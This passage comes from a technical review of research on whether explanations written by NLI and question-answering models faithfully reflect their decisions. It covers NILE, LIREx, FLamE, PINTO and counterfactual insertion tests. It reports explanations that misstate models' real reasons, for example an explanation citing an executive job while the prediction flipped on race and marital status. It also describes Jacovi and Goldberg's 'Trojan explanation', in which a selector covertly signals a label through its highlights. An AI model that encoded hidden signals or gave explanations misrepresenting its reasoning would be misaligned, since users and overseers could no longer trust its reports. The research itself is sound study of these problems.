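Without the explanations, four of the five processors do no better than chance. This follows from their design, so it isn't good evidence of strong dependence on the explanations. The Independent processor, for instance, then computes all three labels' scores from the same sentences, so the scores are equal. The Append processor doesn't have this constraint, and it loses only half a point.

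Processors trained without the mismatched examples still got 88% to 90% of the labels right when the explanations were shuffled so that each was about some other pair of sentences. They apparently used each explanation only to identify which label it was written for, and inferred the correct label from the original pair of sentences.

With the mismatched examples, accuracy fell to about chance on the same test, and Kumar and Talukdar conclude that this version behaves as intended. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the test repeats the mismatch that the processor had learned to penalise. A random explanation usually mentions the wrong people and objects. The processor could check that the explanation is on the right subject, recognise the label from its form, and judge the sentences without using the explanation's reasoning. The false explanation "A bird is not a duck" would pass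 both checks. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their fix may still allow other biases. A stricter test would keep the explanation's subject and form but make its reasoning bad.

### Hiding the label from the generator

Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, objected that generators trained for a single label write false explanations whenever that label is wrong. In their example, the premise is that a man is playing the drums, and the hypothesis is that he is playing a musical instrument. The explanation for entailment is "Drums is a musical instrument", the one for contradiction is "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument", and the one for neutral is that drumming doesn't always involve playing an instrument. They also wanted to allow several explanations for one label. If a man stands on his motorbike in the premise and sits in a car in the hypothesis, one can explain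 the contradiction by pointing out that he can't both stand and sit, or that a motorbike is not a car.

The LIREx system works in four steps. A RoBERTa model called the rationaliser receives the premise, the hypothesis and one of the labels, and marks the words of the hypothesis that matter for that label. A single GPT-2 generator then receives both sentences, with the marked words in square brackets, but not the label, and writes an explanation. These two steps run once for each label. A selector then picks one of the three explanations, and a final classifier predicts the label from the sentences and the chosen explanation.

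The label can therefore affect an explanation only through the choice of words to mark. In the drums example, the rationaliser marked "musical instrument" for all three labels. Zhao and Vydiswaran found that it tends to fall back on words that suit the correct label when no words suit the label it was given, and they welcomed this. But the generator then gets the same input for all three labels, so it has no basis for writing different explanations.

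To see what hiding the label changes, they compared explanations for one example. The premise is that families at an amusement park are waiting in line for a ride, the hypothesis is that people are waiting to see a movie, and the gold label is contradiction. The table summarises each explanation.

| Label given to the system | Generator sees the marked words and the label | Generator sees only the marked words |
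|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Anyone who waits in line must be there for a movie. | The people in the line aren't there for a movie. |
| Neutral | Nothing shows that the line is for a movie. | An amusement park is different from a movie. |
| Contradiction | The line is either for a ride or for a movie. | The line is for one or the other and can't be for both. |

The generator produced a false rule to justify entailment when it was given the label, but with the label hidden, its explanation for entailment gives a reason against entailment. Zhao and Vydiswaran count all three explanations in the last column as reasonable, and for this pair they are more sensible than the false rule. But they no longer explain three different labels. Hiding the label reduces false justifications by giving up the consistency that a label prefix provides.

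The selector in LIREx is an ordinary classifier that reads the premise and hypothesis but not the explanations. It predicts a label and picks the explanation generated for that label. The final classifier is then trained to reproduce the selector's probabilities. LIREx thus predicts a label, looks up an explanation for it and predicts again, and the explanation changes the outcome only if it leads the final classifier to depart from the selector's prediction.

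LIREx reached 91.87% accuracy on the SNLI test set, averaged over five runs, compared with 91.55% for the same kind of classifier without explanations. The 0.32-point gain is statistically significant but amounts to about 31 of the 9,824 test pairs. On the two MultiNLI sets, the differences were −0.27 and +0.06 points. Some of the SNLI gain may come from training on another model's probabilities instead of hard labels, which can improve a classifier even without explanations. Zhao and Vydiswaran do not compare a version trained on these probabilities without explanations.

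Removing the explanation from the trained system lowered accuracy from 91.87% to 91.07%, and removing the sentences lowered it to 62.21%. Zhao and Vydiswaran take this as a sign of faithfulness. But the 0.8-point drop is small, and some of it could have occurred because the final classifier had never trained on inputs without an explanation.

Zhao and Vydiswaran also replaced the selector's choice with a random one of the three explanations. Accuracy barely changed with LIREx's own explanations (91.80% to 91.55%), but with NILE's it fell from 91.46% to 85.58%. They attribute this drop to false statements in NILE's explanations. The same drop would occur if the final classifier used NILE's explanations to infer which label the selector had picked, since a random explanation would often indicate the wrong label. LIREx's explanations differ less from label to label, so choosing one at random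 lowers accuracy less.

### Keeping the cues and changing the content

*FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) tests more directly what a classifier uses when it chooses between explanations. GPT-3 wrote an explanation for every label, and the researchers trained a RoBERTa classifier with 355 million parameters on 16 examples per label. In one example, men are playing frisbee and the question is whether a group is playing. GPT-3 explained "true" with "Men are playing a game of frisbee" and "false" with "Frisbee is not a type of game."

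The classifier reads the sentences with one explanation at a time and scores every label each time. Three explanations and three labels give nine scores, and the largest one determines the prediction:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y}\; \max_{y'}\; f(y \mid x, e_{y'}).$$

The winning label $y$ can differ from the label $y'$ for which GPT-3 wrote the explanation. In training, the classifier had to predict the gold label from all three explanations, including those for wrong labels, because a weak defence of a wrong label could be a clue to the correct one.

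This raised accuracy on e-SNLI to 84.3%, compared with 78.6% for the best system without explanations, but the explanations were poor. Zhou and colleagues rated the explanations for 20 examples. Only 45% of those written for the correct label logically supported it, although 95% were worded in the right form for that label. For wrong labels, the figures were 15% and 75%.

They then took the explanation behind the largest score and randomly replaced its nouns and some of its verbs. For example, "The man is smiling, not frowning" could become "The sailor is creating, not working", which keeps the "not" but is unrelated to the example. The prediction changed for only 4.5% of e-SNLI examples. It never changed on e-HANS, a dataset whose explanations are formulaic and always contain "not know" when the label is neutral. When every explanation came from another example with the same label, 7.5%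 of the e-SNLI predictions and 11.5% of the e-HANS predictions changed.

Another of their measurements is stronger evidence against treating the highest-scoring explanation as the reason for the prediction. After the nouns and verbs changed, the highest-scoring explanation on e-SNLI was one written for a different label 45.2% of the time. So the prediction usually stayed the same even when the explanation that had supposedly produced it no longer scored highest.

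Zhou and colleagues conclude that label cues are the main reason why faulty explanations help, though they accept that the classifier may use other signals. Their test removes content and keeps cues, but they don't test the reverse, so they can't fully distinguish a classifier that uses cues from one that mostly relies on the original sentences. Their system also combines its predictions with those of a classifier that sees no explanations, which could keep the result stable. The 5.7-point gain shows that the explanations helped, but on this evidence their arguments were not the main reason.

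### Whether choosing makes an explanation a reason

An explanation can only be a reason for the prediction if changing it can change the prediction. This is possible in NILE but not in the post-hoc control, which is an advantage of NILE's design, and Kumar and Talukdar rightly stress that it makes the explanations testable. But the explanations may still not affect the prediction, because a chooser that sees the original input can solve the task directly, and ordinary training rewards it for the right label whether or not it uses the explanations.

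PINTO tries to train this habit away. Its 20-billion-parameter language model writes an explanation for each answer to a multiple-choice question, and a small T5 model scores each answer with its explanation. In training, Wang and colleagues also mask the explanations or replace 30% of their tokens at random. On these damaged inputs the T5 model learns from a softened target,

$$Q' = (1 - \epsilon)\,Q + \epsilon\, U,$$

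where $Q$ puts all the probability on the gold answer, $U$ spreads it evenly over the options and $\epsilon$ sets the mixture. The model thus learns to be less confident when the explanation is missing or garbled.

They tested the result by giving the T5 model explanations written for a different question with the same answer options. Accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA, the dataset behind CoS-E, and by 1.55 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. With ordinary training, the falls were 0.88 and 0.35. Even after the larger falls, the model still answered most questions correctly with the wrong explanations. But the falls are less trivial when compared with the total benefit of having explanations, which was about three points on each dataset. The T5 model seems to get most answers from the question and options, and to need the explanation for only a few.

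Such tests can understate the role of an explanation. If the input and the explanation are each enough to get the right answer, removing either one doesn't change the answer, although the chooser may have used both. NILE-PH avoids this ambiguity by hiding the input from the chooser, so everything it learns about the example has to come through the explanations. It can't rely on the form of the explanations alone either, because every example comes with one explanation in each label's form. NILE-PH is therefore the best case for the claim that selection makes explanations causal, though it loses at least 3.4 points of accuracy on SNLI.

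Even there, the explanation may work in a way that readers would not guess. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss systems in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor sees only those words. The selector could decide the label itself and signal it to the predictor through, for example, the number of commas it highlights. They call this a Trojan explanation. It is more than a theoretical worry, because they could predict such systems' decisions better than chance from the positions of the highlights alone. For one system that classified film reviews, their accuracy was 69%, where guessing gives 50%.

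NILE trains its generators on human explanations before the processor exists, so the generators and processor can't learn a shared code. The processor could still learn accidental signs that a label is wrong. Each generator is trained only on pairs with its own label, and its sentences may become vaguer or more awkward when that label doesn't fit. A processor that relied on these flaws would depend on the explanations and often be right, but it wouldn't be choosing a label because of the argument in its explanation.

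Even if the processor does judge explanations on their merits, it chooses by comparing them, and NILE presents only the winner. In the Aggregate design, contradiction can win mainly because the entailment explanation was a poor one such as "A dog is a cat", but the reader sees the explanation for contradiction and takes that to be the reason. An honest account would include all the explanations and their scores. The comparison also assumes that only the right label has a good explanation, which is doubtful for natural language inference. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) uses explanations that language models wrote for all three labels to approximate how human annotators disagree about a pair, which makes sense only if more than one label can be reasonable for the same pair.

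Current models respond to competing arguments, but not only to their substance. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges in 15 real legal cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Each model judge read one argument for each side, written by different models acting as advocates. Depending on the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, even though each argued both sides equally often on average. Telling an advocate which arguments lawyers had made in the real case helped it only slightly, so presentation probably mattered more than legal content. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials.

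Some small models in that experiment seemed hard to persuade when they read arguments for both sides. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting showed little preference for the stronger advocate, but it abandoned its original verdict 82% of the time when it read an argument for only the opposite side. Suttle and Lillis suggest that such models can't tell strong arguments from weak ones when they see both. Such a model might be easily influenced by explanations but still unable to choose the best one.

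Another option is to replace the learned chooser with fixed rules. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a language model builds a network of arguments about a claim, and a formal procedure computes the verdict from the arguments' scores and connections. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) lets users change an argument's confidence score or add a supporting or attacking argument, and then updates the verdict. The language model still scores the arguments unless a user intervenes, so the unexplained part of the decision is now how it scores them.

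### When there are many possible answers

The number of explanations grows with the number of labels. This is practical for three labels, but for the 200 species in Hendricks and colleagues' bird system, NILE's design would need 200 fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, or about 69 billion parameters. LIREx avoids the extra generators but still produces one explanation per label. PINTO uses one generator for all answers and puts the answer in its input, so the answers can change with every question. The variant by Hase and colleagues that explains each answer choice does the same. Wang and colleagues applied PINTO to questions with up to eight options. For each option, the large model writes an explanation and the small model computes a score.

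Grouping the labels reduces the number of explanations needed. *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that prompts a language model to explain why a claim is true and why it is false, using separate evidence for each. A small trained model then predicts the label from both explanations. One of the datasets has six labels, from "pants-fire" to "true", but the system writes only two explanations, so a verdict of "half true" has no explanation of its own.

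Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, ask a model to justify each candidate answer and then to estimate its confidence given all the justifications. Open-ended questions have no list of labels, so they suggest getting candidates by retrieval or from another model. This narrows the choice before any explanation is written, and a correct answer missing from the candidates can't be chosen. They also found that the confidence scores depended on the order of the justifications, so they shuffled the order and averaged the results, which adds model calls to a method that already needs one justification per candidate.

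## Whether an explanation written after the label reports the reasons for it

When a classifier reads several explanations before choosing a label, they can affect its choice, but in ordinary label-first generation the label is final before the explanation begins. For this reason, critics call label-first explanations rationalisations.

Rajani and colleagues distinguished reasoning from rationalisation with two prompts for the same GPT model. In the reasoning setting, the prompt contains the question and the choices and ends with "commonsense says". The model writes an explanation without seeing an answer, and a separate BERT classifier reads the explanation and the question before choosing an answer. These explanations raised accuracy on the CoS-E development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. In the rationalisation setting, the label comes first, and the prompt ends with the chosen answer and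 "because". Narang and colleagues warned that their own label-first model might be making up its explanations, and called them only a surface-level improvement in interpretability.

The two settings differ less than their names suggest. In both, GPT learned from the same human explanations, written by people who knew the correct answer, and 58% of those explanations contain it. A model that imitates them will often name an answer when it is supposed to be still reasoning. We can tell from the order of the text what an explanation could have influenced, but not how the model arrived at its answer.

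### What the order rules out

An explanation written after the label can't have caused the label, but it may still describe what did, just as a surgeon's notes can be accurate even though they are written after the operation. Whether the explanation is accurate depends on where its content comes from.

The classifier in the earlier example predicts contradiction for "The woman is sleeping" because of the word "sleeping", without using the premise about chopping onions. Its explanation could draw on three sources.

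| Source of the explanation | Example | Would it change if the classifier reached the same label for another reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The label alone | "The two sentences can't both be true." | No |
| The input and the label, through a separate computation | "Nobody can chop onions while asleep." | No |
| The features that produced the label | "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'." | Yes |

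A separately computed explanation, such as the one about chopping onions, is accurate only when the classifier happens to use the same plausible reasons that the explainer generates. It will be wrong when the classifier relies on something unexpected, which is when a reader most needs an accurate explanation.

Camburu recounts a medical example. In a dataset used to predict which pneumonia patients would die, those with asthma had a lower death rate because hospitals knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster. A network trained on these data could rate a patient as low-risk because of the asthma. A doctor asked to justify the same rating would look for reassuring signs elsewhere in the record, and a model trained to write like the doctor would probably cite such signs too.

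A single Transformer can report the reasons for a label better than a separate explainer can, because it can generate each word of the explanation using intermediate results from earlier positions, including results that went into the label.

Training on human explanations does little to encourage the model to use that access for accurate reporting, because those explanations describe why people accept a label rather than what led the model to predict it. Such training can even penalise an accurate report. If a classifier relies on an accidental pattern that no annotator mentions, describing the pattern makes the text less like the human explanation and increases the loss.

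Narang and colleagues wrote their own explanations for some CoS-E questions. These scored only 0.51 on BLEU against the dataset's explanations, while their largest model's scored 5.17. Some of the dataset's explanations are nonsense, such as "american horror comedy film directed" for an answer about cooties. The researchers infer that the model had picked up accidental features of the dataset, including its annotators' habits, rather than become better at explaining than they were.

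Based on the table, an ideal test would keep the input and the label fixed, change the reason for the label, and check whether the explanation changes too. Researchers rarely know the reason or how to change it, so most tests change the input instead.

### Whether the label and the explanation fail together

Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large model could learn to predict labels and to imitate human explanations without using the same information for both. They ran two tests for a link between these tasks in their T5 models that generate the label before the explanation.

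The noise test adds random numbers to the vector $x_i$ that represents each input token:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues raised the variance $\sigma^2$ in steps and measured the quality of both the labels and the explanations. If only one had become much worse, the two could not be closely linked. They scored an explanation by how much it helped a second model predict the gold label.

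On CoS-E version 1.0, label accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and the explanation score was lowest at 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept the answer "have fun" and a sensible explanation up to a variance of 15. At 20, it no longer produced a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other two datasets gave similar results.

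The attribution test asks whether the same words matter to both outputs. Let $\ell_k$ be the score that the model gives to the $k$-th token it writes. The importance of input token $i$ for the label is

$$a_{\text{label}}(i) = \sum_{k \in \text{label}} \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell_k \right\rVert_1,$$

which measures how strongly the scores of the label's tokens respond to a tiny change in $x_i$. The same sum over the tokens of the explanation gives $a_{\text{explanation}}(i)$. Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of input tokens by one of these measures, trained a new model on the masked data, and checked the other output.

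Masking the tokens that mattered for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than masking random tokens did, but less than masking the tokens that mattered for the label. Masking the tokens that mattered for the label also damaged the explanations more than random masking did. Both results held on all three datasets.

Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An explanation that doesn't depend on anything the label depends on can hardly describe how the model chose it. But an explanation from a separate computation would probably have these properties too. If a predictor and an explainer shared no weights, heavy noise in the question would still ruin the output of both. Words such as "hamburger" and "friends" would matter to both, because they are needed to answer or explain the question. Random masking often removes words like "the",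 so masking the content words that a measure picks out should do more damage, whatever the model's reasons were.

The label-first order also makes the tests easier to pass. When noise garbles the label, the explanation has to continue from garbled text. Because the explanation score uses gold labels, even a model that only restated its label would seem to give worse explanations as its labels became less accurate.

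The model generates the label before the explanation, so a bad explanation can't lower label accuracy. The fall in label accuracy after masking words important to the explanation is therefore better evidence than the other masking results that the two outputs depend on some of the same input. It still doesn't show that they depend on it in the same way.

### Contradictory explanations from one model

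Another approach is to search for two sensible inputs whose explanations can't both be true. For example, a model might answer that a picture contains an animal "because there is a dog in the image", but that the same picture doesn't show a Husky "because there is no dog in the image". Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, built an automatic search for such pairs and applied it to the version of ExplainThenPredict with attention, which generates the explanation before the label.

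For each test pair, the search keeps the premise and takes the model's explanation of the original hypothesis. It then creates statements that contradict this explanation, either by deleting "not" or by moving the content into another label's template. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep". A second network, trained to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, writes a new hypothesis that might lead the original model to produce the contradictory statement. The search succeeds only if the original model, given the new hypothesis, produces one of the prepared statements word for word.

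One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and generated "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search succeeded 1,044 times and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. They therefore estimate about 443 realistic pairs from 9,824 test items, a success rate of 4.51%. A better search might find more, because this one used simple rules and required an exact match. However, the 4.51% doesn't measure how often ordinary users would meet contradictions. Camburu and colleagues also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none.

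A contradiction between explanations shows that something went wrong, but not what. At least one explanation may misreport the decision, or the model may have decided badly on at least one input. In the dog example, the model might have detected the dog when it processed one question and missed it when it processed the other. Both explanations would then be faithful to how the model decided, although one is false.

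In the snowboarding case, a bad decision seems more likely than a false report of the reasons for it. The network that predicted "contradiction" received only the explanation, so the false statement about snowboarding was its entire input. In a label-first model, a wrong label alone can produce a contradiction, since the explainer may generate text that supports the label by denying an ordinary fact. We therefore can't apply the 4.51% rate to label-first models or assume that contradictions in them have the same cause.

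Explanations that do not contradict each other may still be unfaithful. An explainer with stable knowledge of the world could justify every label without contradicting itself and never mention the pattern the classifier used.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the most favourable evidence for current models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on similar inputs. They tested 18 models available in January 2026, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered two-choice questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon, or which of two groups a self-driving car should hit.

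Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, then guessed how that model would answer an altered question. In six of the seven datasets, the altered question came from a real record and differed from the original in at most two details. Using real records avoids impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Each predictor saw the original question and answer and guessed twice, once with the explanation and once without it. An explanation that only restated the answer therefore gave the predictor no new information. This largely avoids the leakage that complicates scores based on recovering a label from its explanation.

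Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictors' average accuracy. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. The largest possible rise was 27.50 points, so the normalised gain was 9.55/27.50, or 34.7%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

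They also counted "highly misleading" cases, in which all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. The table lists these alongside the gains for six of the models.

| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.01% | 81.14% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
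| GPT-5.2 | 72.50% | 82.05% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.63% | 82.44% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62% | 79.68% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

In one misleading case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to let a car continue into a barrier, killing four men inside, instead of swerving into four women who were crossing on a red signal. Both explained that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, both chose to swerve. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and its explanation mainly cited her executive job. It reversed the prediction when the woman was black and divorced, although the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

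A case can count as misleading even if the explanation didn't cause the error. All five predictors might have guessed wrong without it too. Some models also give different answers when asked the same question twice, so no explanation could make their answers fully predictable. But this randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%.

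The gain also varied widely by topic, averaging 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations by Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30.4%, so the predictors would have done better without them. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average gain may not give enough assurance where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

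The researchers randomly asked for the answer first in some prompts and the explanation first in others, and their published gains combine the two. The result therefore supports the explanations of current models in general, but we can't tell from it how well the explanations written after the answer did.

Most of the models also wrote a reasoning trace before giving the answer or the explanation. An explanation placed after the answer could then summarise that trace, which the trained T5 models could not do. Gemma 3 was the only family without traces, and its larger models still had gains of 34% to 37%.

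Mayne and colleagues came close to the ideal test of whose reasons an explanation gives. They kept the question and answer fixed but replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, a model's own explanations did better than the replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The best models of the GPT-5 family, for example, had a normalised gain of 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

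One of their examples shows how this can happen. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee on a low salary would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasised low pay and an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. In the altered question, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still expected her to leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer to the altered question when given that model's own explanation, but were wrong when given the other model's explanation.

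But the replacements preserved between 88% and 95% of the gain, so a model that knew only the question and the answer, with no access to the original model's computations, could provide most of the benefit. A gain of 35% therefore doesn't measure how much a model reports about its own decision. The explanations could still be true, since models with similar training may well use similar reasons.

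Part of the gain may have little to do with reasons. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that altering the question would change the answer. The predictor gpt-oss-20b did so in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and the explanations reduced this to 18.2%. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as the explanations correcting a bias in the predictors. Any argument for the original answer might have a similar effect by making a change seem less likely. The two strongest predictors, which had less of this bias, gained about 5 points of accuracy from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

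The advantage of a model's own explanations is better evidence that they carry information about that model. Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to the model's privileged access to its own workings. It remained when they turned off reasoning in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so reasoning traces can't be the whole cause. But the advantage could have a simpler cause. A model that generally treats short tenure as important will tend to use it when predicting and mention it when explaining, even if the explanation comes from a separate computation. Ruling this out would require cases where a model's reason for a particular answer differs from the reasons it usually gives.

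### Training explanations to be more faithful

Ordinary training may already raise the normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues measured it at successive stages in the training of Olmo 3, a family of models with public checkpoints. The gain was flat or falling during pretraining and rose over the later stages that turn the model into an assistant, although one stage of instruction training lowered it. It reached 34.3% for the final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. We can't tell from a single model family which part of the process was responsible.

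Training directly for faithfulness needs examples of faithful explanations, which human annotators can't supply. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, obtained approximate ones from the model's own behaviour. They replaced each word of a text in turn with "[REDACTED]" and measured how far the probability of the predicted label $\hat y$ fell:

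$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w}).$$

The word with the largest fall became the explanation. For a negative prediction on "I hate waking up early", it might be "hate".

They fine-tuned Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to give this word after their own predicted label. In two other formats, the model rewrote the text with the word blanked out, or changed one word so that the prediction would flip. An explanation passed if the change it indicated flipped the model's prediction. Pass rates rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and format. Training on gold labels instead mostly had little effect on pass rates or lowered them.

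The table gives the results for the format in which the model names a word. It also gives label accuracy, which matters for interpreting the pass rates.

| | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Label accuracy before | Label accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 12.0% | 30.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
| 7B, SNLI | 19.9% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| 7B, news topics | 24.8% | 19.9% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
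| 13B, sentiment | 14.0% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| 13B, SNLI | 17.7% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
| 13B, news topics | 18.5% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

A fall from 81.5% to 59.7% is hard to dismiss, though Doi and colleagues say that training did not seriously harm classification. The fall also makes the pass rate harder to interpret. If training makes a classifier less confident in its labels, removing almost any word may flip the prediction, and the explanations will seem more faithful without having improved. Training on gold labels gave results that fit this concern. On news topics, it raised the 13B model's accuracy to 90.5% and lowered its pass rate to 9.9%.

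The sentiment results are more convincing because accuracy and pass rates rose together. The trained models' pass rates are also better than they look, because they came within about five points of those for the most influential words, which served as the training examples. Those words passed only 34.2% of the time for the 7B model and 30.4% for the 13B model, because removing one word often isn't enough to flip a prediction. With only two labels, no other single word could do much better.

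The improvement also carried over to other tasks. The 13B model trained to name influential words for sentiment improved by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics. Training in the other two formats did not transfer reliably. Doi and colleagues suggest that the models may have gained a general ability to explain themselves. The models could instead have learned which words usually sway a classifier, such as "hate" or "not", without using any information about their own decisions. Training one model on another model's influential words would help distinguish these possibilities. A single word also leaves out most of what a written explanation contains, such as how the premise and the hypothesis relate.

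Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, worked with full sentences but trained a model to answer related questions consistently with its explanations. If a model says that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. For each explanation, GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions like this and Claude 2 answered them in line with the explanation. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these examples, the share of follow-up answers that matched what its explanations implied rose from 66.7% to 73.3%. On seven datasets not used in training, it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%.

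Like Zhao and Daumé's score, this measure does not assess faithfulness, a distinction Chen and colleagues also make. Their training sometimes made an explanation more precise, but in other cases it left the explanation unchanged and changed the answers to related questions. A model can therefore improve on this measure by giving false answers that match its explanation, such as that penguins fly.

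## Answer first or explanation first in prompted models

Most people who want an explanation from a language model today ask for it in the same prompt as the answer, rather than training a model to explain itself. The wording of the prompt usually determines which comes first. If the answer comes first, it becomes a label prefix for the explanation.

### Answer fields and imposed labels

Software that calls a model often requests the reply in a structured format with named fields, such as JSON. The model generates the fields in the order they appear. In one test by Liang and colleagues, a Qwen model was given an airport photo and asked to choose what the orange vehicles were for. With the answer field first, it wrote "B. shuttle" and then a rationale that described small shuttles or service vehicles. The whole rationale was conditioned on "shuttle", just as the label-first T5 models conditioned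 their explanations on the label.

When a model generates its own answer before explaining it, the answer is one that its internal computations favoured, whereas a label supplied from outside doesn't come from those computations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) created worked examples for prompts by taking questions that the model had answered wrongly, giving it the gold label and having it explain that label. On average, these explanations were more useful as examples than the model's explanations of its wrong answers. But they can't be accounts of why the model chose the gold label, because it had chosen a different answer. A reader who sees only a label and an explanation can't tell whether the model chose the label or was given it.

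Other parts of the prompt also affect what follows the label. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, used a format with three fields: a label, words quoted from the input as evidence, and an explanation. On e-SNLI pairs translated into Hindi, masking the quoted words changed Qwen2.5-7B's label 71.9% of the time when the prompt asked for a Hindi explanation and 46.1% when it asked for an English one. The explanation came after the evidence, so it couldn't have influenced which words were quoted, but the model had read the language instruction before writing anything. Swapping the evidence and explanation fields made little difference, but the label came first in every version, so the swap doesn't show what moving the label would do.

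Asking a model for its answer first can make that answer less accurate. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compares output formats for GPT-4o-mini on hard maths problems. Accuracy was about 60% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 51% when the reply had to be valid JSON, a difference that was not statistically significant. It fell to 10% when the model had to submit its answer through a function call, because the model then wrote only the function's arguments and no reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar account of prompts that ask for the conclusion first, where the model produces an answer before the reasoning that could inform it. The order matters most for problems that need several reasoning steps, and many e-SNLI pairs need none.

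### A test with inserted words

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of the two orders. They tested 75 models from 13 families, 41 of them tuned to follow instructions. The open models ranged from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, and the seven commercial ones included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The newest models date from early 2025, and none of the 75 writes a long reasoning trace before replying.

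Their main test checks whether explanations mention the words that affected the label. The model first labels and explains an item from e-SNLI, ECQA or ComVE. The researchers then insert a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and run the model again in a fresh context. Most random insertions sound odd, so they keep only the 5% that another model rates as most natural. The impact of an insertion is the total variation distance between the label probabilities before and after it,

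$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{y} \left| p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x') \right|,$$

where $x'$ is the text with the extra word. An impact of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that all the probability moved to other labels. The researchers also record whether the new explanation contains the inserted word, with $m = 1$ if it does and $m = 0$ if not. The score, called the correlational counterfactual test, is the correlation between $m$ and $I$ over 20,000 insertions per dataset.

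In one item, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she wants them to enjoy a field trip. Qwen2.5-72B labelled this neutral. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the label to contradiction, with a probability of 97.2%, and the model's explanation mentioned the added word. In another item, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that he is outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" changed the label from neutral (99.8%) to entailment (93.8%), but the explanation cited the sweeping and didn't mention the colour.

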